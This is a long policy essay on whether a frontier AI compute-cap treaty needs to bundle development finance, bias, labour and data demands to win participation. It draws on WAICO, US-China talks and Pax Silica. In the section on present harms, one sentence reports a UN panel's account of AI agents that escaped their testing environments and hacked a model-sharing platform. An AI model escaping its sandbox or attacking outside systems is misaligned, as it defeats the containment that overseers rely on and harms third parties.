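Falling political interest in safety also played a part, but it came too late to have started the trend. The Seoul summit took place, and France picked the themes for the Paris summit, before Donald Trump won the 2024 election. The change of government in Washington helps explain why nobody with much influence insisted on making frontier risk the main topic again. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days of the Paris summit. Some safety work continued alongside the declarations, including an international scientific report on AI risks that governments had commissioned at Bletchley.

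The sequence of signatures gives little support to the idea that safety-minded governments had to widen the agenda to keep other governments involved. A host's choice of themes can still reflect bargaining, and France may have chosen jobs and energy partly because it expected them to attract more participants.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its stated aim is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair".

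RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) gives a more practical list. RCC is a regional association of communications authorities, and six of its countries are founding members of the new organization, WAICO. WAICO's objectives include wider access to AI technologies and services, and safe and ethical AI. Its main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make different systems work together and support open-source development. A member could do all of this without restricting any training runs.

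Twelve of the founders are Asian and ten are African, and Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Russia, Serbia and Belarus also signed (TNW, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The United States is not among them, and neither is any other major Western democracy, according to Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, their observations from the AI conference that opened in Shanghai the day after the signing.

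The members' expectations are fairly easy to infer from what China offered. At the conference, Xi Jinping promised 5,000 AI training places over five years for people from developing countries, and cooperation centres with the African Union and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW thought China had been making progress in Southeast Asia with this kind of capacity building. China also promotes its open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In *Token diplomacy*, Capelouto (2026) describes Chinese officials and executives pitching these models to ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and elsewhere in a side room in Geneva that July.

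Open-weight models are an odd inducement for an organisation to offer, and a poor club good in terms of participation linkage, because a government can use them without joining. Xi also offered the training places to developing countries in general, not just members. Membership probably adds a say over technical standards and some goodwill in Beijing, and founding members give up little to get these.

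Some governments that China is courting are reluctant to depend on it. Capelouto reports that Tanzania, where Chinese firms built the national fibre network with Chinese state loans, is developing a model that local start-ups can build with either Chinese or American technology. The head of Cameroon's IT agency described a pilot for civil servants that runs on an IBM mainframe. The supply of open models is also less certain than the speeches implied. Graylin and colleagues cite press reports from July that Beijing was considering restricting exports of China's most advanced models, although the heads of Chinese labs reported no pressure to close theirs.

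Alvin Wang Graylin, one of the contributors, thinks China intends to use WAICO to set standards and create dependence before the UN can agree on anything binding. He also thinks WAICO's training and computing programmes could easily work alongside the proposed UN fund for AI. He favours sending observers to WAICO over boycotting it.

Safety is among WAICO's aims, but possibly not in the sense that a sponsor of a compute cap would want. Graylin's contacts near the Chinese regulators used the word mainly for information security and control of content, and he doubts that proposals about AI escaping human control would get far with them. He expects more interest in stopping people from using AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons. Several people he met also supported, without prompting, an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy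 Agency. If WAICO took up that idea, it would add a security function to a development body, the reverse of the sequence that worries critics of bundling.

Development was WAICO's purpose from the beginning, and WAICO imposed no restriction, so China did not have to add development to win anyone's consent to one. The 29 signatures confirm that an offer of access appeals to many governments, but they do not show how much those governments would accept in return.

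### The talks between the United States and China

Leaders rarely meet to discuss only one subject, though their governments can negotiate as narrowly as they like. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Asia Times (2026) expected frontier AI risks and the protection of intellectual property to top the agenda. Intellectual property was an American grievance, since the Trump administration accuses Chinese labs of copying American models by training on their outputs. Officials from the two countries had discussed AI earlier that month during consultations on economics and trade (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

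The visit ended without a formal AI agreement. Three analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology note in *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) that American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met. The two governments then confirmed that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a round in November. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

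The AI channel came with a long list of other results. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, the two sides

- extended their trade truce by two months and kept working on tariff cuts for about $30 billion of goods;
- agreed that China would import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028;
- continued talks on the supply of rare earths, which China had restricted in response to American tariffs;
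- planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

The announcements did not make the AI channel conditional on coal or tariffs, as a package deal would. Each side benefits from hearing quickly about a dangerous incident in the other's country, and a warning line requires little of either, so neither needed to offer concessions to get the other's consent. Of the other items, the military memorandum is the closest in substance, because an AI incident could look like an attack.

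What Chinese participants wanted next is better evidence of linkage. Graylin ranked the requests he heard in Shanghai by how often and how strongly people made them. The top request was to remove Chinese companies from American sanctions and export-control lists. Participants also asked for access to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Several people told him that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let Chinese labs have more computing power, because a lab short of chips will cut corners on testing.

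A sceptic would call that last link tactical, because more chips would also help a lab to train a stronger model and nothing would oblige it to use them for tests. Graylin reports the sceptics' complaint that removing companies from the lists would give China real capability in exchange for goodwill, but he favours a conditional trial with a few non-sensitive firms, which Washington could reverse. The problem is worse for a compute cap, because the concession China wants most is more compute.

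The United States had not made that trade by late November. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He also told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Joe Biden and Xi had made a similar statement in 2024, limited to the use of nuclear weapons.

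The scope of the newer commitment is unclear from Bessent's account. He spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at others of major actions or operations. Covering any military decision would affect far more of how armed forces work. He was clear that competition over AI would not affect the agreement.

The incident channel was also unfinished. On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later the dialogue was still due that month, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The leaders had also arranged to meet at the G20 summit in Florida.

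An agreement that starts without links to other issues can acquire them later. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled several military talks and suspended climate talks with the United States. It could also cancel or suspend the AI dialogue over an unrelated dispute, which would be a problem because the dialogue matters most during a crisis.

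### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. It is as much an economic alliance as a security one. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, described its aims as part of a race to make American-led systems "the global default".

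India was not in the original Pax Silica group, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. ANI's *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* reports that it joined in February 2026 on the sidelines of the New Delhi summit. By the end of June, the non-binding declaration had 24 signatories, including the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands, and Taiwan had endorsed its principles separately. Tanner and colleagues also report that in June the United States and 34 other countries signed a looser joint statement on a pro-growth approach to AI.

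A more detailed text followed on 15 November. The State Department's list of signatories, given in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), has ten governments: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Early reports, such as InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), counted nine because they left out Singapore.

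The San Francisco Declaration is broad in a different way from the Paris text. It covers materials, software, know-how, ports, power networks and communications. Its working groups are to deal with innovation policy, the use of AI in major industries, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. The signatories agreed to strengthen enforcement of their national rules against the theft or illicit transfer of sensitive technology. They also expect access to new technology and protection for private investment.

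China offers models that anyone may download, while the United States offers chips and closed models to governments it trusts. Because Washington can withhold its chips and models, they work better as club goods, but recipients can rely on them less. Capelouto reports that abrupt American export controls on two Anthropic models in June disrupted companies and governments abroad and increased interest in alternatives. The State Department warns that China's offers lead to dependency on Chinese infrastructure.

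The money behind the American offer is uncertain. In March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. A separate project, worth up to $50 million, would start in Panama with a system to verify shipments of sensitive cargo. Panama had joined Pax Silica in June, and the project appears to benefit the new member while also serving the group's main purpose. Inspectors enforcing a compute cap could use the same records.

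European governments have been more hesitant about the November text. The Financial Times expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign soon after the first ten. It also reported, according to the summary in 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), that some EU members feared the American rules were too broad and could limit Europe's freedom to regulate. The declaration has no common list of controlled technologies and no binding export controls, so the signatories still have to settle both.

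Pax Silica has attracted several states that a compute treaty would need, including South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates. They joined for investment and secure supplies, though the group offered no chapter on bias or global development fund. But the group exists largely to reduce its members' dependence on China. The San Francisco Declaration does not name China, but the Chinese foreign ministry responded by complaining about exclusive small circles. Recruiting chip suppliers this way could make it harder to bring in China, which a compute cap must also restrain.

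### Breadth, membership and what members must do

The number of subjects an agreement covers has no consistent relationship to the number of parties that join. The New Delhi declaration is very broad and has 88 endorsements. WAICO is also broad and has 29 members. The San Francisco Declaration covers subjects from minerals to ports and had ten signatories on its first day. The incident channel was meant for two governments, so only two agreed to it. Their agreement does not settle whether those two would be enough for a cap.

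The American-led texts are slightly more comparable because one sponsor produced all of them within a year. A general statement in favour of growth drew 35 governments, the Pax Silica declaration drew 24, and the more specific San Francisco text drew ten. This fits the expectation that membership falls as commitments get deeper. However, the evidence is weak because the State Department presented the San Francisco text at a retreat for founders and expected more signatures within days.

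Governments also join rival initiatives. Kazakhstan entered Pax Silica in late June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Brazil, China and Russia could sit together in WAICO, and India could sign an American supply-chain text after hosting a summit that China endorsed. These agreements demand so little that governments don't have to choose between them, so a signature shows only that joining was easy.

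Even a strong correlation between breadth and membership would not show which caused the other. Inviting more participants may itself lengthen the agenda, as Koremenos and her co-authors would expect. Each sponsor also chose its subjects and guests to suit its own aim. Britain wanted attention for a danger, China wanted partners for its technology and standards, the two rivals wanted to avoid a crisis, and the United States wanted allies against economic pressure.

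These four cases therefore cannot establish that a broader agenda causes governments to join. Better evidence would be a case in which a government refused a burdensome limit on its own AI development, then accepted the same limit after the sponsors added something it had asked for. No one has yet proposed such a limit in any of these talks.

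## How development, bias, labour and data demands could enter a frontier AI agreement

Governments have not yet had to say what they would want in return for accepting a limit on frontier AI, but they have said a good deal about what they want from AI governance in general. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements in the general debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

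*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway launched an appeal the same week for testing frontier models before deployment, independent evaluation, common standards and work on a possible international institution. Norway counted 22 leaders who supported it at launch. The appeal could be a starting point for a narrow agreement. If governments turned it into treaty talks, they would probably hear four demands that differ considerably in what meeting them would require.

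| Demand | Tie to catastrophic risk | Could money satisfy it? | What a treaty body would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development finance and computing power | Weak, except for help with testing AI systems | Mostly | A fund and rules for sharing it out |
| Protection from bias | Weak, though some tests overlap | Only a small part | Access to AI systems that hospitals, courts and welfare offices use |
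| Labour protection | Weak, except for whistleblowers | Retraining, but not rights at work | Authority over employers |
| Data governance | Mixed, because records of training data could help inspectors | Payment for data, but not control over it | Authority over how organisations collect, share and sell data |

The leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, made all four demands in a single statement in July 2025. Their guidelines exclude military uses of AI. The group includes China, which has frontier developers, and the United Arab Emirates, which hosts data centres, so a cap would need the consent of some of the states making these demands.

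### Development finance and computing power

At the Global Dialogue in July 2026, Uruguay, speaking for the G77, asked governments to make capacity building a "permanent pillar" of cooperation on AI. The group wanted support for universities, research centres and regulators as well as training courses, and it asked for technology transfer and voluntary financing. In New York that September, Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, called for affordable access to modern technology. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, backed a capacity fund and linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt. Cobalt gives her country some leverage, though probably less than the Netherlands gets from lithography machines, because most cobalt goes into batteries.

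Money would meet most of this demand. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes a 2025 plan for a global fund that would give every country a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models. A development bank could run such a fund without changing the compute treaty. The sums under discussion are small. If the G77's 134 members equally shared the $3 billion António Guterres has asked for, each would get about $22 million. Yao's *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (2026) reports that Brazil alone plans to invest about $4 billion in AI over four years.

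A government with money may still be unable to buy chips. Schoemaker (2026), in *The Politics of Inevitability*, argues that under Pax Silica, who may buy computing power already depends on political alignment with Washington. Recipients might therefore want export licences as well as cash. The United States could also grant these licences outside the treaty.

Subsidised chips do little to prevent a catastrophe, and they would give inspectors more data centres to watch. The demand for help with testing AI systems is more useful, because a government with its own testers could check a developer's safety claims. The South Centre wants developing countries to have institutions that can test and verify AI systems, and Yao's team at Fudan University in Shanghai lists safety evaluation tools among the things that rich and poor countries should build together.

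Civil society groups have asked for something much larger, a "CERN for AI" named after the European physics laboratory. CADE describes it as a public computing facility with a network of research centres. A development bank could pay for it, but if the compute treaty's inspectorate ran it, the inspectors would be checking their own employer's data centres.

Some governments also worry about being shut out of frontier AI or depending on those who control it, and no fund would remove that worry. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his country took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports that he also backed the China-led initiative for AI cooperation. In their paragraph on artificial general intelligence,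 meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, the BRICS leaders worried that a few actors would control it and make others dependent. They did not mention people losing control of it. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models.

These are objections to the cap itself. Sponsors could respond by changing its terms, for example by giving every member access to whatever a joint laboratory builds. That concession would be difficult, but it would not add a new subject, such as labour or bias, to the agreement.

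### Bias and discrimination

Civil society groups have made more detailed demands on bias than governments have. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions asked governments to look beyond technical safety to social effects. They want developers to assess effects on women before deployment, and they want AI systems in clinics, courts and welfare offices to meet a minimum level of performance for each demographic group. The BRICS leaders asked for independent audits and standards for assessing bias. The G77 mentioned safeguards against bias in one line of its July statement and added that such principles must come with "concrete support", which makes part of the demand a request for finance.

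The coalitions point out that the 2.2 billion people who are still offline are largely missing from the data that developers use. A grant could fund medical records or recordings in languages that current models handle badly. But a patient misdiagnosed by a hospital's system needs someone with the authority to make the hospital fix or withdraw the system, and a grant alone doesn't provide that.

The compute inspectorate would be poorly suited to enforcing a minimum level of performance. A hospital's diagnostic model or a court's risk score may use a tiny fraction of the computing power that a cap allows, so inspectors would never see it. A treaty body would need results for each demographic group from the places that use these systems, and some power to suspend the systems.

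Testing for bias overlaps a little with testing for catastrophic risk. A team that tests whether a frontier model helps people make pathogens already has access to the model and could run a bias test during the same visit. But a good score on that test would not establish how the model behaves after a welfare office has adapted it to local records.

### Labour and employment

In Derechos Digitales' *Joint Submission to the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the International Trade Union Confederation and three other organisations want employers to bargain with workers' representatives before introducing AI systems, tell workers when AI makes decisions about hiring or firing, and give them a human review of those decisions. They also argue that AI forums should take up these subjects instead of leaving them to the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that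 writes labour treaties.

BRICS labour ministers promised in 2025 to invest in digital skills and protect workers' rights as AI changes employment. But Education International, a federation of teachers' unions, complains in *New United Nations report reveals need for stronger international oversight* (2026) that the Global Dialogue left out collective bargaining and much of AI's effect on work.

Money could pay for retraining or support people who lose their jobs, but it would not give a worker the right to appeal a dismissal. A treaty needs rules that bind employers to do that, and most employers are not involved in frontier training.

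Protecting whistleblowers would directly help to enforce a cap. The unions' submission praises a California law that protects employees who report AI safety risks. An engineer who knows about a hidden training run may be the inspectorate's best source, so a treaty could reasonably include similar protection. Other labour demands relate to model training but have little bearing on catastrophic risk. An ILO session at the WSIS Forum (2026) called for fair conditions for people who label training data and moderate content. Better pay for these workers would be welcome, but it would not make a dangerous model much safer.

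The ILO has already written some of the rules that unions want. On 12 June 2026 its annual conference adopted Convention 193, which Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026) describes as the first global treaty with binding labour standards for gig work. Companies must tell platform workers about automated systems before hiring them, and a person must review any automated decision to stop a worker's pay or close their account. According to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* (2026), platforms cannot avoid these duties by using intermediaries or operating across borders.

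The vote on the new ILO convention was 406 to 8, but its rules on algorithms were contentious. Derechos Digitales' *New ILO convention recognizes AI as a tool for labor management* (2026) reports that employers considered "regulating technology" to be outside the ILO's mandate, and that the United States was among the governments that supported their arguments. The same objection would be even stronger against labour rules in a treaty about computing power.

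### Data governance

Governments and campaigners make several different demands about data. The South Centre wants countries to treat training data as a sovereign resource, so that they control how companies mine it and share in the profits. The G77 more cautiously proposed exploring the idea of "Data for Development". The BRICS leaders wanted access to good data for developing countries and protection for copyright holders whose work AI companies use without permission. The civil society coalitions want communities to have a say over non-personal data.

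These aims can conflict. If one country forbids companies to take its crop records abroad, a poorer neighbour may lose the data it needs for its own farming model.

Companies or their governments could settle the question of profits by paying a fixed annual sum, much as developed countries do under the high seas agreement, without tracing how much each dataset earned. But a payment would not give a government the power to decide who may copy its health records.

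Some data rules could help inspectors. The coalitions want developers to disclose what they train on, which would show whether a model had learned from, say, detailed work on dangerous viruses. Records of how much data a developer used would also help to check the cap. For the initial training of a standard language model, researchers estimate the number of operations as

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of words and word fragments it trains on. A model with 100 billion such values and 20 trillion words and fragments would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than PauseAI's proposed limit. If its developer had declared only 3 × 10²⁴, the data records would expose the gap. A dishonest developer could falsify those records too, so inspectors would want to compare them with the chips' electricity use.

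Inspectors need only the training records of the largest models. Most data governance covers banks, health services, advertisers and phone apps, and a body that regulated data in all of these areas would need authority over information that has no connection to frontier models.

### From a state's demand to a power to inspect

The hypothetical path below shows how one concession could widen the compute treaty. Suppose a host state with strong unions refuses to admit inspectors unless the treaty requires a person to review every dismissal that an AI system recommends. The state wants to extend to all workers a protection that Convention 193 gives to platform workers.

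The sponsors may refuse this condition because they think the state is bluffing or expect little leakage through its data centres. They could also offer to pay for retraining instead. The United States might leave the talks, since White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2026 that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". States have made their consent conditional on another subject in the law of the sea, but no government has yet done so over a limit on frontier AI.

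A sentence in the preamble about decent work would be the easiest concession to make. The host state might accept it if it mainly wanted something to show its unions. A preamble creates no duty by itself, although lawyers can use it to interpret the articles that follow. Many demands end up only in non-binding language like this. Terrorism and arms trafficking appear in the cybercrime convention's preamble but not in its list of offences. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) likewise reported that the New Delhi declaration contained no concrete commitments.

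If the host state holds out, the negotiators may write an article that obliges parties to guarantee human review. Opponents can still weaken it by changing "shall ensure" to "shall consider" or adding an exception. Convention 193 shows that a demand can survive this stage, because unions campaigned for rules on automated decisions and delegates then turned several of them into binding articles. The delegates also added a duty to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, which Derechos Digitales fears companies will use to keep their algorithms secret. The convention is only moderate evidence for the compute treaty, because writing labour rules is the ILO's ordinary work.

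Once the article exists, governments will disagree about what counts as a review. They could set up a committee on work, or send the question to the ILO and take it no further themselves. The high seas agreement created a committee on capacity building to help carry out its articles on that subject. But a committee can also be all that a demand produces. In the Global Digital Compact, governments set up a working group on data because they could not agree on obligations.

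The committee might ask each party to report how many dismissals AI systems recommended and how many of those a person overturned. Governments could refuse, or file reports that are late and incomplete. Reporting duties like this are common. The high seas agreement has one for genetic resources, and ILO members report on the conventions they have ratified.

The inspectorate would need staff to read the reports and may ask for money to hire labour lawyers. The frontier states would probably pay most of the budget and could insist that contributions be voluntary, as rich countries did for police training under the cybercrime convention. The seabed chapter went further by requiring members of the International Seabed Authority to fund its regular budget, but the 1994 revision removed their duty to finance its mining company.

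The last step would be the power to inspect companies. If unions complained that a company's reports were false, the committee might want to send inspectors to the company's personnel office. That would require a new article or an amendment, and many governments would resist because they already have their own labour inspectors. Inspectors who know how to count chips would also be poorly qualified to judge whether a dismissal was unfair.

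The law of the sea is a partial precedent even for this step, because the treaty gave the Authority a right to inspect mining installations. But governments created the Authority for the seabed rather than extending an existing inspectorate to a new field. Neither the UN's digital negotiations nor the AI summits provide an example of such an extension.

A long path gives opponents many chances to stop a demand. If each of the six moves after the state's first condition had an independent 70% chance of success, an invented figure, about 12% of demands would end in a power to inspect. With four such demands, also independent, there would be about a 39% chance that at least one got that far. The moves are not really independent, because a state strong enough to win a treaty article may also be strong enough to win a budget. Negotiators can also skip most of the path by writing a function into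 the founding text, as they did for the seabed.

### The case for including present harms

Some of these additions deserve consideration on their merits, even though sponsors might resist them and even if no state would leave the talks over their omission. AI systems already harm people. Education International reports that the UN's scientific panel found discrimination against women, children and racial minorities, and growing use of children's likenesses in deepfakes. The civil society coalitions add that AI is changing welfare, farming and health care in poorer countries faster than institutions can monitor. A government that regularly deals with these problems could reasonably ask why an AI treaty should omit them.

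These harms may be smaller in scale than a catastrophe, but that does little for the people they affect. Present harms also can't be neatly separated from future catastrophes, because frontier systems are already causing incidents. The Center on International Cooperation describes the panel's account of OpenAI agents that escaped their testing environments in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

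Countries without frontier developers also have a claim to be heard. The ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) observes that the countries most exposed to AI's consequences have had the least say in its governance. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the General Assembly that every state should have a chance to shape rules for a technology that will affect all of them. Their claim is particularly strong for a cap, because these countries would be giving up the option of training their own frontier systems.

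But a country can have a say in the rules without getting a chapter on a subject it chooses. Governments could give Barbados a vote on the level of the cap and still leave employment out of the treaty, though they would have to expect Barbados to use that vote to raise the subjects it cares about.

Another argument for including these demands is that doing so would make the safety rules work better. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a single UN-centred framework for safety and equal development. It comes from a project led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, and treats differences in countries' capacity and priorities as obstacles to cooperation on safety. The argument is plausible for testing skills and incident reporting, since a government that cannot evaluate a model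 must rely on foreigners to tell it whether the model is dangerous. It is much less convincing for bias in hiring or royalties on farm data.

### Whether another body would do the job better

Even if a demand is justified, the compute inspectorate may be the wrong body to meet it. Labour is the clearest example. Each member sends two government delegates, a union delegate and an employers' delegate to the ILO's conference, and all four vote. Those delegates know far more about dismissals than negotiators sent to discuss chips. The civil society coalitions themselves want more money for the UN human rights office and closer coordination with the UN's existing working group on data.

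Many developing countries dislike dividing the work among organisations in this way. The BRICS leaders wanted to avoid fragmented and duplicate efforts "at all costs". A small foreign ministry cannot send experts to five organisations, so rich states with large delegations would have an advantage in every one of them.

Unions have a more specific reason for distrust. Employers argued at the ILO that technology was outside its mandate. If the sponsors of a compute treaty then argue that labour belongs at the ILO, a worker fired by an algorithm may get no help from either the ILO or the treaty. Convention 193 covers only platform workers and binds only the countries that ratify it. Argentina, Chile and three other Latin American governments abstained from the vote, and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised the General Assembly in September that his country would not regulate AI in advance.

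The argument for a separate body therefore depends on what the available body can do. It is fairly strong for finance, which development banks can handle, and for the labour rules that the ILO has already adopted. It is weaker for data, where the UN working group can only discuss and recommend. Bias may be the hardest of the four to assign to an existing body. The UN human rights office can advise and report, and the Council of Europe has a convention on AI and human rights that covers discrimination, but neither can send anyone into a hospital to test its software.

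## Whether bundling is needed to win participation

The claim that a frontier AI agreement has to bundle other issues rests on three premises: the agreement needs members beyond the leading powers, those states will not join for safety alone, and linked benefits will persuade them to join. If any of these is false, bundling is not needed to win participation.

### How many members a cap needs

Together, the United States and China could cap nearly all of today's frontier training. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of China's, which are the next closest, and the two countries hold most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers.

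A deal between only the United States and China would probably not last. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt led by the two countries but argue that it must extend to all others. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

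The number of states that could break a cap depends on how strict the cap is. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations. They report that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a developer would need about 320 of them, costing $10 million, to reach 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. Reaching PauseAI's limit of 10²⁵ in the same time would take about 3,200 chips, costing $100 million. Dozens of governments could afford either sum, although they would also need engineers, electricity and a building.

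Better algorithms would lengthen the list. If they cut the computing power that a given system needs by two-thirds each year, a system that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 10²⁴ in two years, and the chips to train it in 90 days would cost about $11 million at the same prices. Sponsors who lowered the cap to match would need the cooperation of more governments.

But the supply of chips is concentrated, and few of those governments can make their own. If the main suppliers belonged to the agreement and refused to sell to outsiders, money alone would not buy a frontier system. States that already host many chips would still matter, because an outsider with enough chips could catch up quickly. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. He also thinks members might have legal grounds to leave the treaty if an outsider gained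 a realistic chance of overtaking them.

Open-weight models are a weaker reason to seek a large membership than they may appear. However many states sign, they could not recall models that developers have already released. Future releases are easier to control, since the governments of a few developers could forbid them. But if sponsors also wanted to stop people from improving released models on small clusters of chips, they would need enforcement in almost every country. Scher and colleagues would go nearly that far by requiring approval for training above 10²² operations and banning groups of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities.

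The World Internet Conference favors wide membership for a different reason. It says people will see the rules as fairer and more legitimate if diverse countries help write them. One of its models is the UN climate convention, in which countries take part as equals but have different responsibilities. A compute treaty could copy this by giving poorer members lighter reporting duties, without adding another subject to the treaty. Scher and colleagues prefer to limit the number of governments that can change the rules, starting with a council of the United States and China. That would make decisions faster, but customs officers elsewhere might be less willing to stop smuggled chips if the council looked like a two-power cartel.

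The agreement needs members beyond the leading powers, but how many depends on the cap. With a cap of 10²⁵ operations, fifteen or twenty governments might be enough for the first few years: the United States, China, the chip suppliers and the largest hosts. A much stricter cap could require nearly every government.

### Mutual visibility, or no agreement at all

Some commentators doubt that the two leading powers should be negotiating a cap or a package at all. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, wants each government to see what the other fears about AI and how it is responding, so that suspicion does not become an excuse to race. She would keep the talks separate from the trade dispute, writing that tariff truces and access to chips "shouldn't be bartered for promises on risks that know no borders."

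Her proposal is modest but would still make a difference, because only five of China's ten leading developers published safety test results with any release over the past year, according to figures she cites from the research group Concordia AI. Sharing such information, like the incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026, would benefit both without either having to compensate the other. But they could learn a great deal about each other's training runs without stopping any of them. The question of what to offer in return would come back as soon as somebody proposed a limit.

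Thorbecke also reports that Chinese officials fear safety talks will become another way to contain China. Keeping chips off the agenda might not reassure them, since export controls are a large part of what they object to.

*AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, advises American officials to hold talks but sign no agreement. R Street cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleship tonnage. When Japan withdrew in 1934, the other parties had spent years planning their navies around limits that Japan no longer accepted. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built an enormous weapons programme. R Street expects similar cheating over AI because AI has no equivalent of tonnage for inspectors to measure.

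This objection is stronger against a limit on what models can do than against a cap on computing power, because inspectors can count chips. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. R Street still has a point, because a count of operations becomes a less reliable guide to a model's abilities each year as algorithms improve. If neither power could ever verify the other's compliance, offering benefits to third countries would not save the treaty.

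### Whether states would join for safety alone

Governments have joined security treaties without getting much else in return. After less than two weeks of talks in Moscow in July 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. About a hundred other governments signed within months, although the treaty offered them no funding or technology.

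The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has 193 parties, and its inspectors visit private chemical plants. It is a less clear example of participation without bundling because it also promises members help if someone attacks them with chemical weapons, and it restricts the sale of some chemicals to non-members.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention required little of most signatories, which had no bombs to test and no chemical weapons to destroy. A compute cap would likewise require little of a country without a frontier AI developer. But France and China, which did have something to give up, refused to join the test ban in 1963. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980.

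Shared fear might persuade such countries this time. Finke assumes that states willing to negotiate a limit would see AI as comparable to nuclear war in the 1960s, when John F. Kennedy reportedly thought there was at least a one in three chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war. Finke links that fear to governments' later acceptance of inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues similarly expect other countries to sign once they understand the risks better. These are forecasts of what governments will believe. In 2026, most governments at the UN were still asking for capacity building first, though nobody had asked them about a cap.

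Scher and colleagues also point out that people who don't worry about losing control of AI might support a halt for other reasons, such as mass unemployment or misuse. A labour minister, for example, might like a cap because it slows automation. The minister's government would then get something it wants from the narrow treaty, even without a chapter on labour.

Large powers can also penalize states that refuse to sign. Scher and colleagues mention economic sanctions, visa bans and controls on exports of chips and the equipment to make them. If both the United States and China backed these controls, a state that refused to sign would have no other large supplier. Today a state cut off by one can turn to the other, so this kind of pressure would work much better after the two had reached an agreement. Export controls would also reduce chip-making countries' sales somewhat and do little about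 chips that a host state already has.

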